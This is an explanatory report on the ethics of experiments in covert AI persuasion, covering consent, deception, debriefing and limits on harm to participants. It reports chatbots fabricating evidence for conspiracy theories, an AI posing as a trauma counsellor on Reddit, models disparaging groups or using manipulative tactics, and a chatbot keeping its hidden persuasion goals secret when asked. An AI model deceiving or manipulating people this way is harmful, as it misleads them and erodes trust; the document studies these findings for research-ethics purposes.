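The researchers learned very little from the profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the experiment. Personalised replies did about one percentage point better than generic ones, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. This lack of a detectable benefit is consistent with the small effect of personalisation in the levers study.

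The biggest gap is that the experiment couldn't test the assumption used to justify its secrecy. The researchers justified the lack of consent by arguing that people behave differently when they are unaware of persuasion. Testing this required a comparison group that knew about the AI, but every AI comment was covert.

### Alternatives to secrecy

Researchers can choose from several options between telling participants everything and telling them nothing.

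| Approach | What people know beforehand | What it can reveal | Cost in validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The topic, the AI and its aim | Response to open persuasion | People may resist or try to please |
| General disclosure | They are in a study that may contain persuasion | Response to a hidden aim, among volunteers | Some stay on guard, and others never join |
| Agreeing to be misled | Researchers will hide or misstate something | Response to a specific deception | People may search for the trick |
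| Asking a similar sample | Nothing | Whether people would probably object | None, but hypothetical answers may be wrong |
| Community permission | Nothing, or a general notice | Behaviour in a real community | Communities that agree may be unusual |
| Consent afterwards | Nothing | Unwarned behaviour | People who withdraw may differ from the rest |
| Waiver | Nothing | Unwarned behaviour | None from consent |

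Several of these can be combined. For example, community permission and a survey of similar people are much stronger when participants can also withdraw their data afterwards.

The transport ministry could test whether full disclosure changes the result. It would ask everyone to consent to a study that may contain persuasive content, then tell a random half of those assigned to the speed-limit chat that the chatbot will argue for a lower limit. With 500 people in each half, and adjustment for earlier answers, the ministry could estimate the difference between the halves to within about 2 points. If both halves changed their views by similar amounts, the ministry would have little reason to hide the chatbot's aim in later studies. The test wouldn't show how people behave when they don't know they are in a study, because all the participants would know.

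General disclosure tells participants less about what they will encounter. Velez and colleagues told voters how long their study would last, what it would pay and that they might encounter persuasive information. The hidden instructions for the chatbot to argue about basic income were headed "Private confidential goals", and in simulated exchanges the default model did not reveal its instructions when asked. Participants had agreed to be studied, but they didn't know what the chatbot had been instructed to do.

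This undermines the Zurich team's claim that research on unaware people must be done without consent. It is only a partial answer, because the warning may have made some people more cautious and discouraged others from enrolling. About 7,100 people started the first survey and 4,423 enrolled, but nobody knows how many of the rest left because of the warning and how many lost interest.

When a study depends on a particular falsehood, people can agree in advance to be misled. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers presented the chatbot as AI and warned in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented to the procedures and then talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, which the researchers revealed at the end. They treated this as "authorized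 deception". The term fits best when people have been told beforehand that researchers will hide something, and people can consent to a study's procedures without being told this.

The warning also has to be specific enough that people who would object can refuse. A warning that "some information may be incomplete" wouldn't prepare anyone for a chatbot that pretends to be a rape survivor. It would be better to tell people that the chatbot may lie about who it is, and to list subjects it will never lie about.

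### Asking people who resemble the participants

If researchers can't ask the participants, they can describe the study to similar people and ask whether they would object. In 2015 the political scientist Scott Desposato did this for field experiments in general, with 3,000 American adults and almost 1,600 current or former members of the American Political Science Association.

In one survey scenario, a researcher sends flyers to registered voters and observes their behaviour. The flyer reminds them to floss, reminds them to vote, or tells them that a candidate has been caught drink-driving. In some versions the voters agreed to take part, and in others they never found out about the study. On a scale from 1 to 7, citizens rated the study's acceptability at 5.27 with consent and 4.47 without it. Scholars' ratings fell much further, from 5.33 to 3.48.

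Even without consent, 55% of citizens considered the study at least somewhat acceptable, compared with 72% when people had consented. Desposato also asked citizens how they would feel about having been included themselves. The share who would rather not have been in the study depended heavily on the flyer:

| Flyer | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to floss | 14% | 29% |
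| Reminder to vote | 16% | 20% |
| Candidate's drink-driving | 30% | 46% |

The 55% is somewhat reassuring for field experimenters, but a majority can't consent for everyone else. If researchers sent the drink-driving flyer to 100,000 unaware voters, about 46,000 would rather have been left out. The survey is more useful for comparing designs. People minded a voting reminder far less than damaging information about a candidate, and both citizens and scholars were less accepting when the flyer came from a fake organisation.

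A government can't use Desposato's figures to judge whether its own chatbot study would be acceptable. Only 11% of the scholars he contacted completed the questions, the survey predates modern chatbots, and the experimenter in his scenarios was a researcher, not the state. A public body should describe its actual design, including its own role, to a new sample and decide beforehand how many objections would stop the study.

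McDermott and Hatemi want stricter standards regardless of what such surveys find. In *Ethics in field experimentation* (2020), they argue that existing protections suit controlled settings but fail when researchers intervene in a whole society, where the intervention can also harm people outside the study. They criticise experimenters for acting without consent or public notice and for neglecting debriefing and follow-up.

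The EGAP members object that nobody can get consent from a whole electorate. This is a good argument against requiring prior consent from everyone a study might affect, but a weaker one against public notice and debriefing, which don't require every voter's agreement.

### Permission, withdrawal and waivers

A community can also have someone entitled to refuse on its behalf. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares moderators to a school administration, which researchers must ask before studying its pupils. She would have required the moderators' permission for the Zurich experiment.

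The moderators had worked with other researchers and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help, especially when researchers approached them first. They would have refused this experiment, so the Zurich team would have lost its chosen site by asking, but it could have approached other communities or recruited volunteers. Researchers who get permission can still conceal which accounts are part of the study. Moderators could announce only that researchers will run some accounts over the next six months. The announcement might make members more suspicious, but it would reach every experimental group alike.

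Moderators' authority over a forum's rules doesn't let them consent on each member's behalf to having an AI system infer that member's ethnicity and politics. A study that profiles people therefore still needs individual consent or a separate legal justification.

Hurst would also have required the researchers to tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Withdrawal respects people's wishes about their data, but it can't undo the exposure and can bias the results. Suppose a covert chatbot persuades 100 of 1,000 people. If 40% of those persuaded withdraw out of embarrassment and 10% of the others also withdraw, 60 persuaded people remain among 870. The apparent success rate drops from 10% to 6.9%. Researchers should therefore report how many people withdrew from each group and how much the withdrawals could have changed the estimate.

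Hurst admits that a committee might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist, which she thinks would probably have disqualified the experiment as low-risk research. A committee can reduce that problem by approving the actual prompts, sample outputs, and a list of claims the AI may not make. Any change to these should require a new review.

If a committee waives consent, participants have to rely on the intervention being mild. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that began on Reddit in April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment became public. With ethics approval from the London School of Economics but without users' consent, the researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments and gave most of them an award worth $1. The award came from an account that looked like either a person or a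 bot, with a message that praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the writer had won a lottery.

The researchers avoided politics, mental health and other sensitive subjects, and the bot identified itself as a bot. The awards didn't make people more active, and lottery awards from the bot may have made them slightly less so. Oda and colleagues write that they are "deeply aware" of the missing consent and the mild deception. They also think collecting more data would be ethically problematic, because the awards don't seem to benefit anyone.

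That second judgement is worth copying because the balance of risks and benefits can change as results arrive, and a committee usually weighs them only once, before a study starts. A public body with a consent waiver should set dates at which it will stop the study unless the expected benefits still justify including more people without asking them.

### When the state asks

Someone who depends on housing benefit can't stop dealing with the benefits office the way a Reddit user who feels misused can leave the forum. People need to be able to refuse safely, and to believe that they can, so an outside organisation should recruit participants and keep the list of who refused. The chatbot also shouldn't appear on a page where people apply for money or renew a licence.

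Consent sought after the study is weaker because a person who learns that the tax office has experimented on them may not dare to complain or ask it to delete their data. A low withdrawal rate would then be poor evidence that people didn't mind.

It is also harder to identify who could give permission on a community's behalf. The Reddit moderators were independent of the researchers and free to refuse. A parliament can authorise a programme of experiments, but the government that wants the results often controls the majority. When a study involves an identifiable group, such as a tenants' forum, the public body should ask the group's organisers for permission. For a study of the general public, it could combine legislative approval with a survey of likely objections and a binding decision by an outside ethics committee.

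The Zurich case shows why the decision should be binding and one person should be accountable for it. The committee had only given advice, the university said the lead researcher had left, and the researchers remained anonymous, so participants had nobody to hold responsible. A government department could create the same confusion by hiring a contractor. It should name a responsible official before the study begins and let participants complain to someone outside the department.

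Secrecy also carries more risk when the state is involved. If people discover that a ministry's chatbot secretly tried to change their politics, they may start to doubt its flood warnings or health advice. That distrust would harm services that had nothing to do with the experiment and people who needed accurate information. Discovery is also realistic. Reddit hid most of the Zurich accounts within two weeks, and two of the supposedly human accounts that Oda and colleagues used were shadow-banned.

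A standing panel would let a public body get people's consent in advance and study them later, when they don't suspect it. For example, 5,000 adults could agree that sometime in the next year they may encounter a chatbot with an undisclosed aim in an app they already use. They would know which public body is responsible, which subjects are off limits and how to leave, but not the month or the topic.

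The ministry could randomly vary the delay between signing up and the first conversation. If people who joined last week respond much like people who joined six months ago, either the warning has little effect or its effect doesn't fade. Asking both groups whether they had suspected anything would help distinguish these explanations. The panel would still exclude everyone who refused to join, and the ministry could observe how they respond to covert persuasion only by experimenting on them despite their refusal.

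## Deception, false content and debriefing

Consent makes the deception easier to defend, but someone who agreed to talk to a chatbot with an undisclosed aim can still come away with a false belief about road deaths or vaccines. The public body that ran the study is responsible for that false belief.

### Four kinds of deception

APSA's 2020 principles list four kinds of deception. The transport ministry's speed-limit study could involve all of them.

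| Kind | What participants get wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is doing the research | The invitation names a polling firm and leaves out the ministry |
| Activity | What is going on | People think they are using an ordinary travel assistant, not taking part in an experiment |
| Motivation | Why the researchers want the data, or how they will use it | The consent form describes a test of writing style, but the ministry wants to learn which arguments work |
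| Misinformation | A fact about the world | The chatbot invents a statistic about child deaths |

The same act can involve both deception about identity and false content. The Zurich team used an invented trauma counsellor to mislead Reddit users, hiding who was behind the account and presenting events that never happened as real.

Under the principles, leaving something out can also be deception, as can choosing literally true words with the intent to mislead. Before deceiving anyone, researchers should consider whether the study needs it, whether a debriefing is possible, and whether people would probably have refused if they had known everything. The last question is difficult for a ministry that leaves its name off the invitation, because the name may be what would have made people refuse.

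### A partner who may be human or AI

In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants which they were talking to. If people had known, the AI's lead would have reflected their opinions of AI as well as the quality of its arguments. The researchers also didn't ask participants to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Having to guess would probably make people look for clues in their next conversation.

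Withholding whether a participant's partner is a human or an AI is an omission, but having the AI claim to be human when asked would be a lie. A public body should therefore script the answer. Human and AI persuaders could both reply that they can't say until the study ends. The consent form can warn that the partner may be either, and the debriefing after the last conversation can reveal which it was.

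If every participant talks to an AI, researchers gain less by not telling them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A ministry testing only its own chatbot can usually tell participants that they are talking to a chatbot.

### Falsehoods nobody planned

Before chatbots, researchers who wanted to study misinformation had to write it themselves, so an ethics committee could read every false sentence in advance. A chatbot writes something new for each participant. It may invent facts even when researchers instruct it only to persuade, as happened in the levers study, so a ministry could misinform hundreds of people without anyone intending to.

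*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on false content. It is the July revision of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the study first posted in January whose consent form warned of inaccurate information. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

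| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
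| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

These are changes from before to after the conversation. The researchers left out a placebo group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change after an unrelated chat.

Standard GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one. It also made false claims when refuting the theory, though far fewer (4.5%). Participants didn't notice they were being misled. In the first two experiments, they rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as no more biased than the one that refuted them, and thought its arguments were stronger. Researchers therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a chatbot stuck to the facts.

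GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models. When told to promote the theory, the model argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. This protected participants but undermined the comparison, because many never received their assigned treatment.

### Keeping false claims out

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the model to be truthful. In the third experiment, GPT-4o's prompt required it to use accurate arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. This cut the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. It also made arguments for conspiracies much weaker, while arguments against them remained about as strong.

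Part of that drop came from refusals. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory and lowered belief by 14 points instead. So the instruction changes the treatment as well as removing false content from it. If a ministry tests both sides of an issue and the evidence favours one, it should report how often the chatbot abandoned the weaker side.

Even a low error rate can expose many participants to false claims. Suppose the speed-limit chatbot makes 12 checkable claims per conversation and 5% of them are false. If the errors fall at random, the chance that a participant hears no false claims is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so roughly 230 of the 500 people in the speed-limit group would hear at least one.

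Researchers can find those claims by checking the transcripts. They have mostly done this to describe their models' output, and Costello and colleagues checked 95,707 claims from their first three experiments. To protect participants, researchers have to finish checking before the participants leave, so that the debriefing can correct what each of them heard.

A stricter method is to give the chatbot a list of facts that the researchers have verified and forbid it to cite anything else. *Misinformation in Experimental Political Science* (Barnfield, 2022) recommends similar "true treatments" for experiments in general. It argues that false information harms the science as well as the participants, because people adjust their other beliefs to make sense of it. Someone falsely told that a lower limit halved child deaths may conclude that the police enforced it strictly, and the ministry then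 can't tell which belief changed their mind.

An approved list of facts has a drawback, because AI's persuasive power seems to depend heavily on how many facts it can produce. Results from a chatbot limited to 60 facts may reveal little about how persuasive an unrestricted one could be. The method suits a ministry testing its own information service, which should work from verified facts anyway, but is less useful for estimating the threat from a hostile campaign.

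Researchers can also review each message before the participant sees it. A person would need a minute or more to check a long reply, and the delay might weaken the effect. A second AI model could check it in seconds and hold back unsupported claims, but the placebo group would have to wait equally long. Reviewers also need a written standard. The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it and still approved the ones that used false identities.

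### A debriefing that reversed the belief

Costello and colleagues gave a two-part debriefing to everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed they understood that they had probably seen some. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards they rated their belief a third time.

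One participant initially rated their belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour at 49 out of 100. The chatbot's fabricated evidence raised this to 99, and the debriefing lowered it to 10. This case is extreme, but average belief followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, it fell 19.2 points from its peak, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below.

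This is encouraging, but the researchers measured belief only minutes after telling people that the AI had misled them, when the expected answer was obvious, and they didn't follow up later. Hearing the case for one conspiracy theory had also raised belief in others that the chatbot never mentioned. The researchers didn't measure those beliefs again after the debriefing, so they don't know whether it lowered them too.

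The overshoot would be a problem in the speed-limit study. If the ministry's correction left people more opposed to a lower limit than they were at the start, the ministry would still have changed their political views. Leaving people with less belief than they started with does little harm when the belief is a conspiracy theory, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

### What makes a debriefing work

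Few researchers check whether their debriefings work. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, reviewed 346 papers and found that fewer than 30% reported any debriefing and almost none had measured its effect. Some researchers probably debriefed participants without reporting it, but others can't learn from those procedures. Murphy and Greene (2023), in *Conducting ethical misinformation research*, discuss "three D's": deception balanced against informed consent, dialogue with participants, and debriefing, which they consider perhaps the most important.

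Telling participants only that some information was false does little to correct their beliefs. In an experiment with 896 Americans, *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* compared such a general statement with a debriefing that refuted each story and linked to sources. Only the specific debriefing significantly reduced belief in false news, and the general one slightly reduced belief in true news, but both made people feel less manipulated. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor test of a debriefing, because participants can be satisfied and still believe false stories.

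Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found similar weaknesses when they repeated a study of vaccine misinformation. Reading the misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in the placebo group. The 5.9-point difference between these effects has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the debriefing may have removed almost all of the effect or none of it.

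Clayton and colleagues' improved debriefing came straight after the outcome questions, contained a full fact-check and required people to click "I affirm" beside a statement that they had seen false information. It improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, whereas a standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The researchers don't know whether the change was sincere or lasting, and people who have just had to affirm a statement may simply repeat it.

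A government should be careful with that method. One statement read, "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab." If a ministry makes citizens affirm its position on a disputed question, it is persuading them again. Asking them to confirm that the chatbot's specific claim had no source would be safer.

Debriefings may also work better if they explain why false beliefs persist. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told people at random that they had done better than, worse than or about as well as the average student on a task. This false feedback still affected people after a standard debriefing. A more detailed debriefing that discussed the process behind such beliefs was better at removing the effect.

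The effects of a conversation may be especially hard to undo. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that misinformation persisted more when people had come up with their own reasons to believe it. A chatbot that asks people why they worry about traffic prompts them to come up with such reasons. Barnfield argues that a false claim can also remind people of other arguments, which still seem convincing after they learn that the claim was false. A debriefing should therefore list the chatbot's errors and also ask people what they now believe and why.

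### Testing the debriefing

Following Clayton and colleagues, a public body can test its debriefing by randomising whether people answer the factual questions before or after it. Suppose the speed-limit chatbot often falsely claims that a neighbouring country halved child deaths by lowering its limit. Suppose also that 20% of the gardening group believe the claim, compared with 50% of the speed-limit participants who answer before the debriefing and 26% of those who answer after it. The debriefing has then removed 24 of the 30 percentage points the chatbot added, or 80%.

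With 250 people in each half of the speed-limit group, the remaining 6 points have a margin of error of about 6.5, so the ministry couldn't tell whether any of the false belief remained and shouldn't report that none did. It should decide beforehand how much remaining false belief it would tolerate and recruit enough people to detect more than that. Everyone should get the correction before leaving, including the gardeners, who encountered the false claim in the question.

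The chatbot will tell different people different falsehoods, so the ministry can take each person's question from their own transcript and ask someone in the gardening group the same question.

Researchers should also ask participants about the false claims again some weeks later, because people may remember a claim after forgetting that someone corrected it. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) followed up 1,547 readers of an Irish news site one week after showing them invented stories about COVID-19. The researchers had refuted each story individually, given the accurate facts and asked people to consent again to the use of their data. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average truth rating of the invented stories fell from 29 to 21.

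The researchers didn't want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so they debriefed every participant rather than keep a control group without a debriefing. For comparison, they showed each person a random half of the stories in the first session and all of them at the follow-up. People rated the stories they had seen refuted as slightly less true than the new ones (19 against 22), which suggests that the correction lasted. But only 37% of the original participants were in the final sample, and they may have been the ones who took the correction most seriously.

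One story was much harder to correct. It claimed that the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for misusing Facebook data. About 22% of people still believed it after a second debriefing. A public body should avoid inventing plausible scandals about real public services, since a failed correction could discourage people from using those services.

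Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they learn of the deception. The psychologists' ethics code quoted in *Honesty in Human Subject Research* requires this and asks researchers to explain any deception as early as is feasible. The article also argues that nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened. The public seems to agree, since Desposato's surveys, according to Barnfield, found that debriefing did not make experiments without consent more acceptable to citizens or scholars.

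Debriefing can itself be unpleasant. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion chatbot with hidden conversational goals, then revealed the goals in interviews. Some participants felt empowered and others disenchanted. After a long study like this one, participants should be able to talk to a member of the research team as well as read a written debriefing.

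### Teaching people to resist

Greene and colleagues suggest that a debriefing might also protect people against misinformation they meet later. Recent tests of short AI literacy lessons offer some support. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short paragraph before a political chat. It warned that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

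If the transport ministry put the same paragraph in its consent form, its 6-point effect might shrink to 3, and it would need about four times as many people to measure the effect equally well. Putting the paragraph in the debriefing avoids that problem. However, Orchinik and Rand tested it only before a conversation, so nobody knows whether it undoes persuasion that has already happened. They also didn't test it on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

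*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of an AI model in training. The lesson made them less susceptible to AI persuasion, but neither their AI literacy scores nor their trust in AI explained this effect. Fifteen minutes is longer than many of the persuasive chats in these studies, so the lesson would fit better in a school or a public course than at the end of a survey.

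### People a debriefing cannot reach

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that online participants who close the browser before the end get neither the full debriefing nor the chance to withdraw their data. At the drop-out rates in the levers study, this would happen to between 9 and 18 of the ministry's 500 speed-limit participants. The ministry can send them the correction through the recruitment platform, but it can't make them read it.

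The problem is worse outside surveys. In a covert experiment on a public forum, the researchers may be able to message the person who received the AI's reply, but not everyone else who read it or heard the invented statistic from a colleague. A public body shouldn't use a false claim if it can't identify the people who will see it.

### True but one-sided arguments

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with the truthfulness instruction, belief in the theory still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. The model had picked suggestive facts and left out the context, which a fact-check of individual claims can't detect.

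It is less clear whether people need a debriefing after true but one-sided arguments. Barnfield argues that accurate information could have had the same effect outside the experiment, and that changing someone's mind with it may even be desirable. People also hear one-sided arguments from politicians and advertisers every day. Since there is no correct opinion on speed limits, a rebuttal from the ministry would also be an attempt to persuade.

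But participants may not know that the chatbot was told to argue only one side, and a small part of the effect can last for months, as it did in the comparison with expert humans. They have an even stronger claim to know when a government chose the side. The ministry owes them a debriefing that tells them which side the chatbot argued and on whose instructions, and that offers the best evidence for the other side. The debriefing should not try to push their opinions back to where they started. The ministry can judge its success by whether participants can name a good opposing argument. If the ministry has also built a chatbot that argues against a lower limit, it could let participants talk to that one.

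## Setting limits on harm to participants and bystanders

In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers under close control, often to test a vaccine or a drug. Experiments on AI-driven influence also expose people to something researchers suspect is harmful. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the medical standards to such research. Its examples include the Zurich experiment, surveys about conspiracy theories, and a 2021 study in which University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the Linux software project without telling its maintainers.

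Even a questionnaire can do a little harm. Sen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which answering 18 questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The increase mostly disappeared when participants could choose between the conspiracy theory and another explanation, instead of only saying whether they agreed with the theory.

### Where the medical comparison fails

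Harm is harder to limit in experiments on influence than in medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In those trials, doctors can choose a germ they know how to treat, control how much of it each volunteer receives, and isolate volunteers until they are no longer infectious. In an influence experiment, a debriefing may correct a false claim, but there is no agreed way to reverse a change of opinion. There is also no known safe level of exposure, since an argument about road safety that bores one person may distress another whose child died in a crash. Participants also go home and talk to their families, so the influence can spread to people who never agreed to take part.

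The comparison can also make committees too strict. If they treat every political argument like an infection, they will demand medical safeguards for a ten-minute chat that is no riskier than a conversation in a pub. Sen and colleagues offer the medical rules as a supplement to existing social-science ethics and don't want them transferred wholesale. An open chat about speed limits needs only a few of the safeguards below, while a month with an affectionate chatbot needs nearly all of them.

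### Choosing the topic and the dose

Medical researchers have to show that no safer method would answer their question. Sen and colleagues point out that social researchers almost always have an alternative, such as a simulation or archived data, so they should explain why the alternative would produce less valid or realistic results.

Simulated participants can reveal a model's bad behaviour before anyone encounters it, but they can't reliably show how often real people would encounter it. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations alongside their real ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often in the artificial ones. To test draft instructions for their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues ran them on opening messages from participants' earlier chats, without sending anyone the replies. The transport ministry could test its prompts in the same way and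 check the replies for insults or dangerous advice.

An experiment should use the least harmful topic that can answer its question. If the ministry wants to know whether longer chats persuade better, it can use speed limits as the topic. Arguing against seat belts would add needless risk, because even one participant who was persuaded could die.

The dose is harder to set because it combines the strength, length and number of conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled it unusually precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study by AISI and Oxford researchers. In it, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship, on a scale from −1 (coldest)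 to +1 (warmest). This gave them more control than written instructions would have. In simulated tests, models following such instructions changed their manner by about four points on a ten-point scale when a user asked them to, while the adjusted model barely changed.

The researchers first tested the chatbot's settings on 297 people and dropped the most extreme settings. People in this first study perceived the chatbot as warmer with each step up the scale, but in the main study attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1. A committee that approved the half-strength version as a cautious compromise would have picked the version with the largest effect on attachment. A public body should therefore test several strengths on a small group and not assume that half the strength has half the effect.

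Reducing the dose by using a gentler chatbot protects each person but exposes more people, because smaller effects need larger samples. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile when the possible harm is severe distress, which a gentler chatbot may avoid altogether. It is less worthwhile when the harm is a small false belief that any exposure might leave behind.

### People at risk, payment and bystanders

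Challenge studies often recruit healthy young adults, but Sen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined a "healthy" participant for online research. They suggest screening out people with known risk factors for believing misinformation, such as job insecurity. They also argue that vulnerability depends on circumstances and isn't a fixed property of certain groups, which is a good reason to screen cautiously. Excluding everyone in insecure work would leave out people the research is meant to protect, and asking about job security would mean collecting more sensitive information.

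The ministry could let people screen themselves. Its invitation could say that the study discusses road deaths and offer another study at the same pay, without asking anyone why they chose it. A month-long study of emotional conversations justifies stricter screening, such as excluding people in a mental health crisis. The ministry should then report how many people it excluded and avoid applying the results to them.

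Payment should cover people's time without tempting them to ignore a risk. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) recommends an hourly rate based on the cost of living, and paying people who leave early for the time they spent. Long studies often add bonuses for staying. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and Velez and colleagues paid $10 for the final survey. These bonuses reduce drop-out, but someone who finds the conversations upsetting loses money by leaving. It would be better to let people stop the chats and still earn the fee for the final survey. This also improves the results, because those people can stay in the intention-to-treat analysis.

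Bystanders can't withdraw from the experiment. They include people who hear a false claim second-hand and the groups a chatbot disparages to win an argument. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of a model's replies when they instructed it to use them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Participants changed their minds more often when the model disparaged another group, and less often when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a ban on appeals to fear and guilt wouldn't make the ministry's chatbot much less persuasive. A ban on disparaging groups might reduce the measured effect, but the ministry should impose it anyway, because the cyclists or young drivers it protects never agreed to take part.

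### Protecting what people reveal

People tell chatbots a lot. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, and warmer versions of the chatbot raised it further. Yet letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Personalisation also added very little persuasion in the levers study, so a public body should leave it out unless it wants to test personalisation itself. In that case, it can ask participants for an age band and a region, and instruct the model not to infer anything else.

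A long study can collect an unusually revealing file on each person. Velez and colleagues had participants' party registration and voting history from voter registers, and the preferences participants imported from their usual chatbots. The researchers kept conversations on a university cloud account and could read transcripts through a dashboard. They needed much of this to run the experiment safely, but a ministry that held the same data would have a record of citizens' politics, money worries and private lives.

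Participants can still be identified after their names are deleted from the transcripts. For example, a bus driver who mentions a village of 400 people and complains about its new speed limit is easy to identify. The ministry should remove such details before analysts see the transcripts, store the transcripts separately from the attitude scores, bar other departments from access, and set a deletion date. The consent form should also say, as McKee advises, when it will become impossible to find and withdraw one person's data.

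Complete anonymity would be dangerous, however, because a participant may tell the chatbot that they intend to kill themselves. An outside recruitment company can hold the list that links participant codes to people. The ministry's safety staff could then ask the company to contact the participant urgently, without the staff learning who the participant is.

### Watching conversations nobody has written in advance

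Because no ethics committee can read a chatbot's conversations in advance, some safeguards have to operate while people are talking.

Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them instantly to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. Participants held 202,521 conversations over the eight weeks, too many for the researchers to read. If one in 10,000 involved a crisis, an automated detector that caught 95% of crises and wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations would find about 19 of the 20 crises and raise about 2,000 false alarms. One person could check the resulting 37 or so alerts a day, but the detector would still miss about one crisis.

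That person has to be on call whenever the chatbot is available. McKee notes that laboratory researchers rarely leave participants unsupervised and argues that online researchers should be just as easy to reach. The person on call also needs the authority to end one conversation, switch off one version of the chatbot, or stop the whole study without waiting for a minister or project leader.

An AI model that checks replies for unsupported claims before participants see them can also block abuse and medical advice. Velez and colleagues used a similar filter to keep the persuasion subtle. It removed closing paragraphs in which the chatbot had brought up basic income unnaturally.

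Participants need a way to stop a session themselves. Kirk and colleagues gave them a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems, yet the researchers classified 23% of them as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the month they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. People are unlikely to press an emergency button over such a slow change. The researchers detected it through repeated surveys, which a long study needs as well as a button.

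An incident log records what happened, which version of the chatbot was running, and what the staff did. The ministry first has to decide which events to log. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* defines harm as something the study plausibly caused that concerns a participant or another relevant person (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024). It advises working out how an intervention could backfire, searching for similar cases, and asking the people it might affect. For the speed-limit study, the resulting list might include bereaved parents becoming distressed and drivers speeding up in defiance.

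Researchers often don't list expected harms before a trial. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a review in which only 15% of trial plans for behavioural interventions did so. But trial staff interviewed for *Recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* complained that logging irrelevant events took up their time and served little purpose. The ministry should log plausible harms in the placebo group as well, for comparison.

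### A stopping rule, worked through

A log protects people only if someone acts on it. Suppose the ministry plans for 2,000 people to talk to a chatbot that argues for or against a lower speed limit, alongside a separate placebo group. It defines an adverse event as either of the following:

- The participant says the next day that the conversation left them very upset or worried.
- An independent reviewer confirms that the chatbot abused the participant or gave dangerous advice.

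A changed opinion doesn't count as harm, and a person harmed more than once is counted once. The ministry decides to tolerate harm to 2% of people, so it expects up to four of the first 200 to be harmed. It pauses the study when there is at least a 90% probability that the true rate is above 2%. It doesn't automatically pause at the fifth case, because five could easily occur by chance even if the true rate were 2%.

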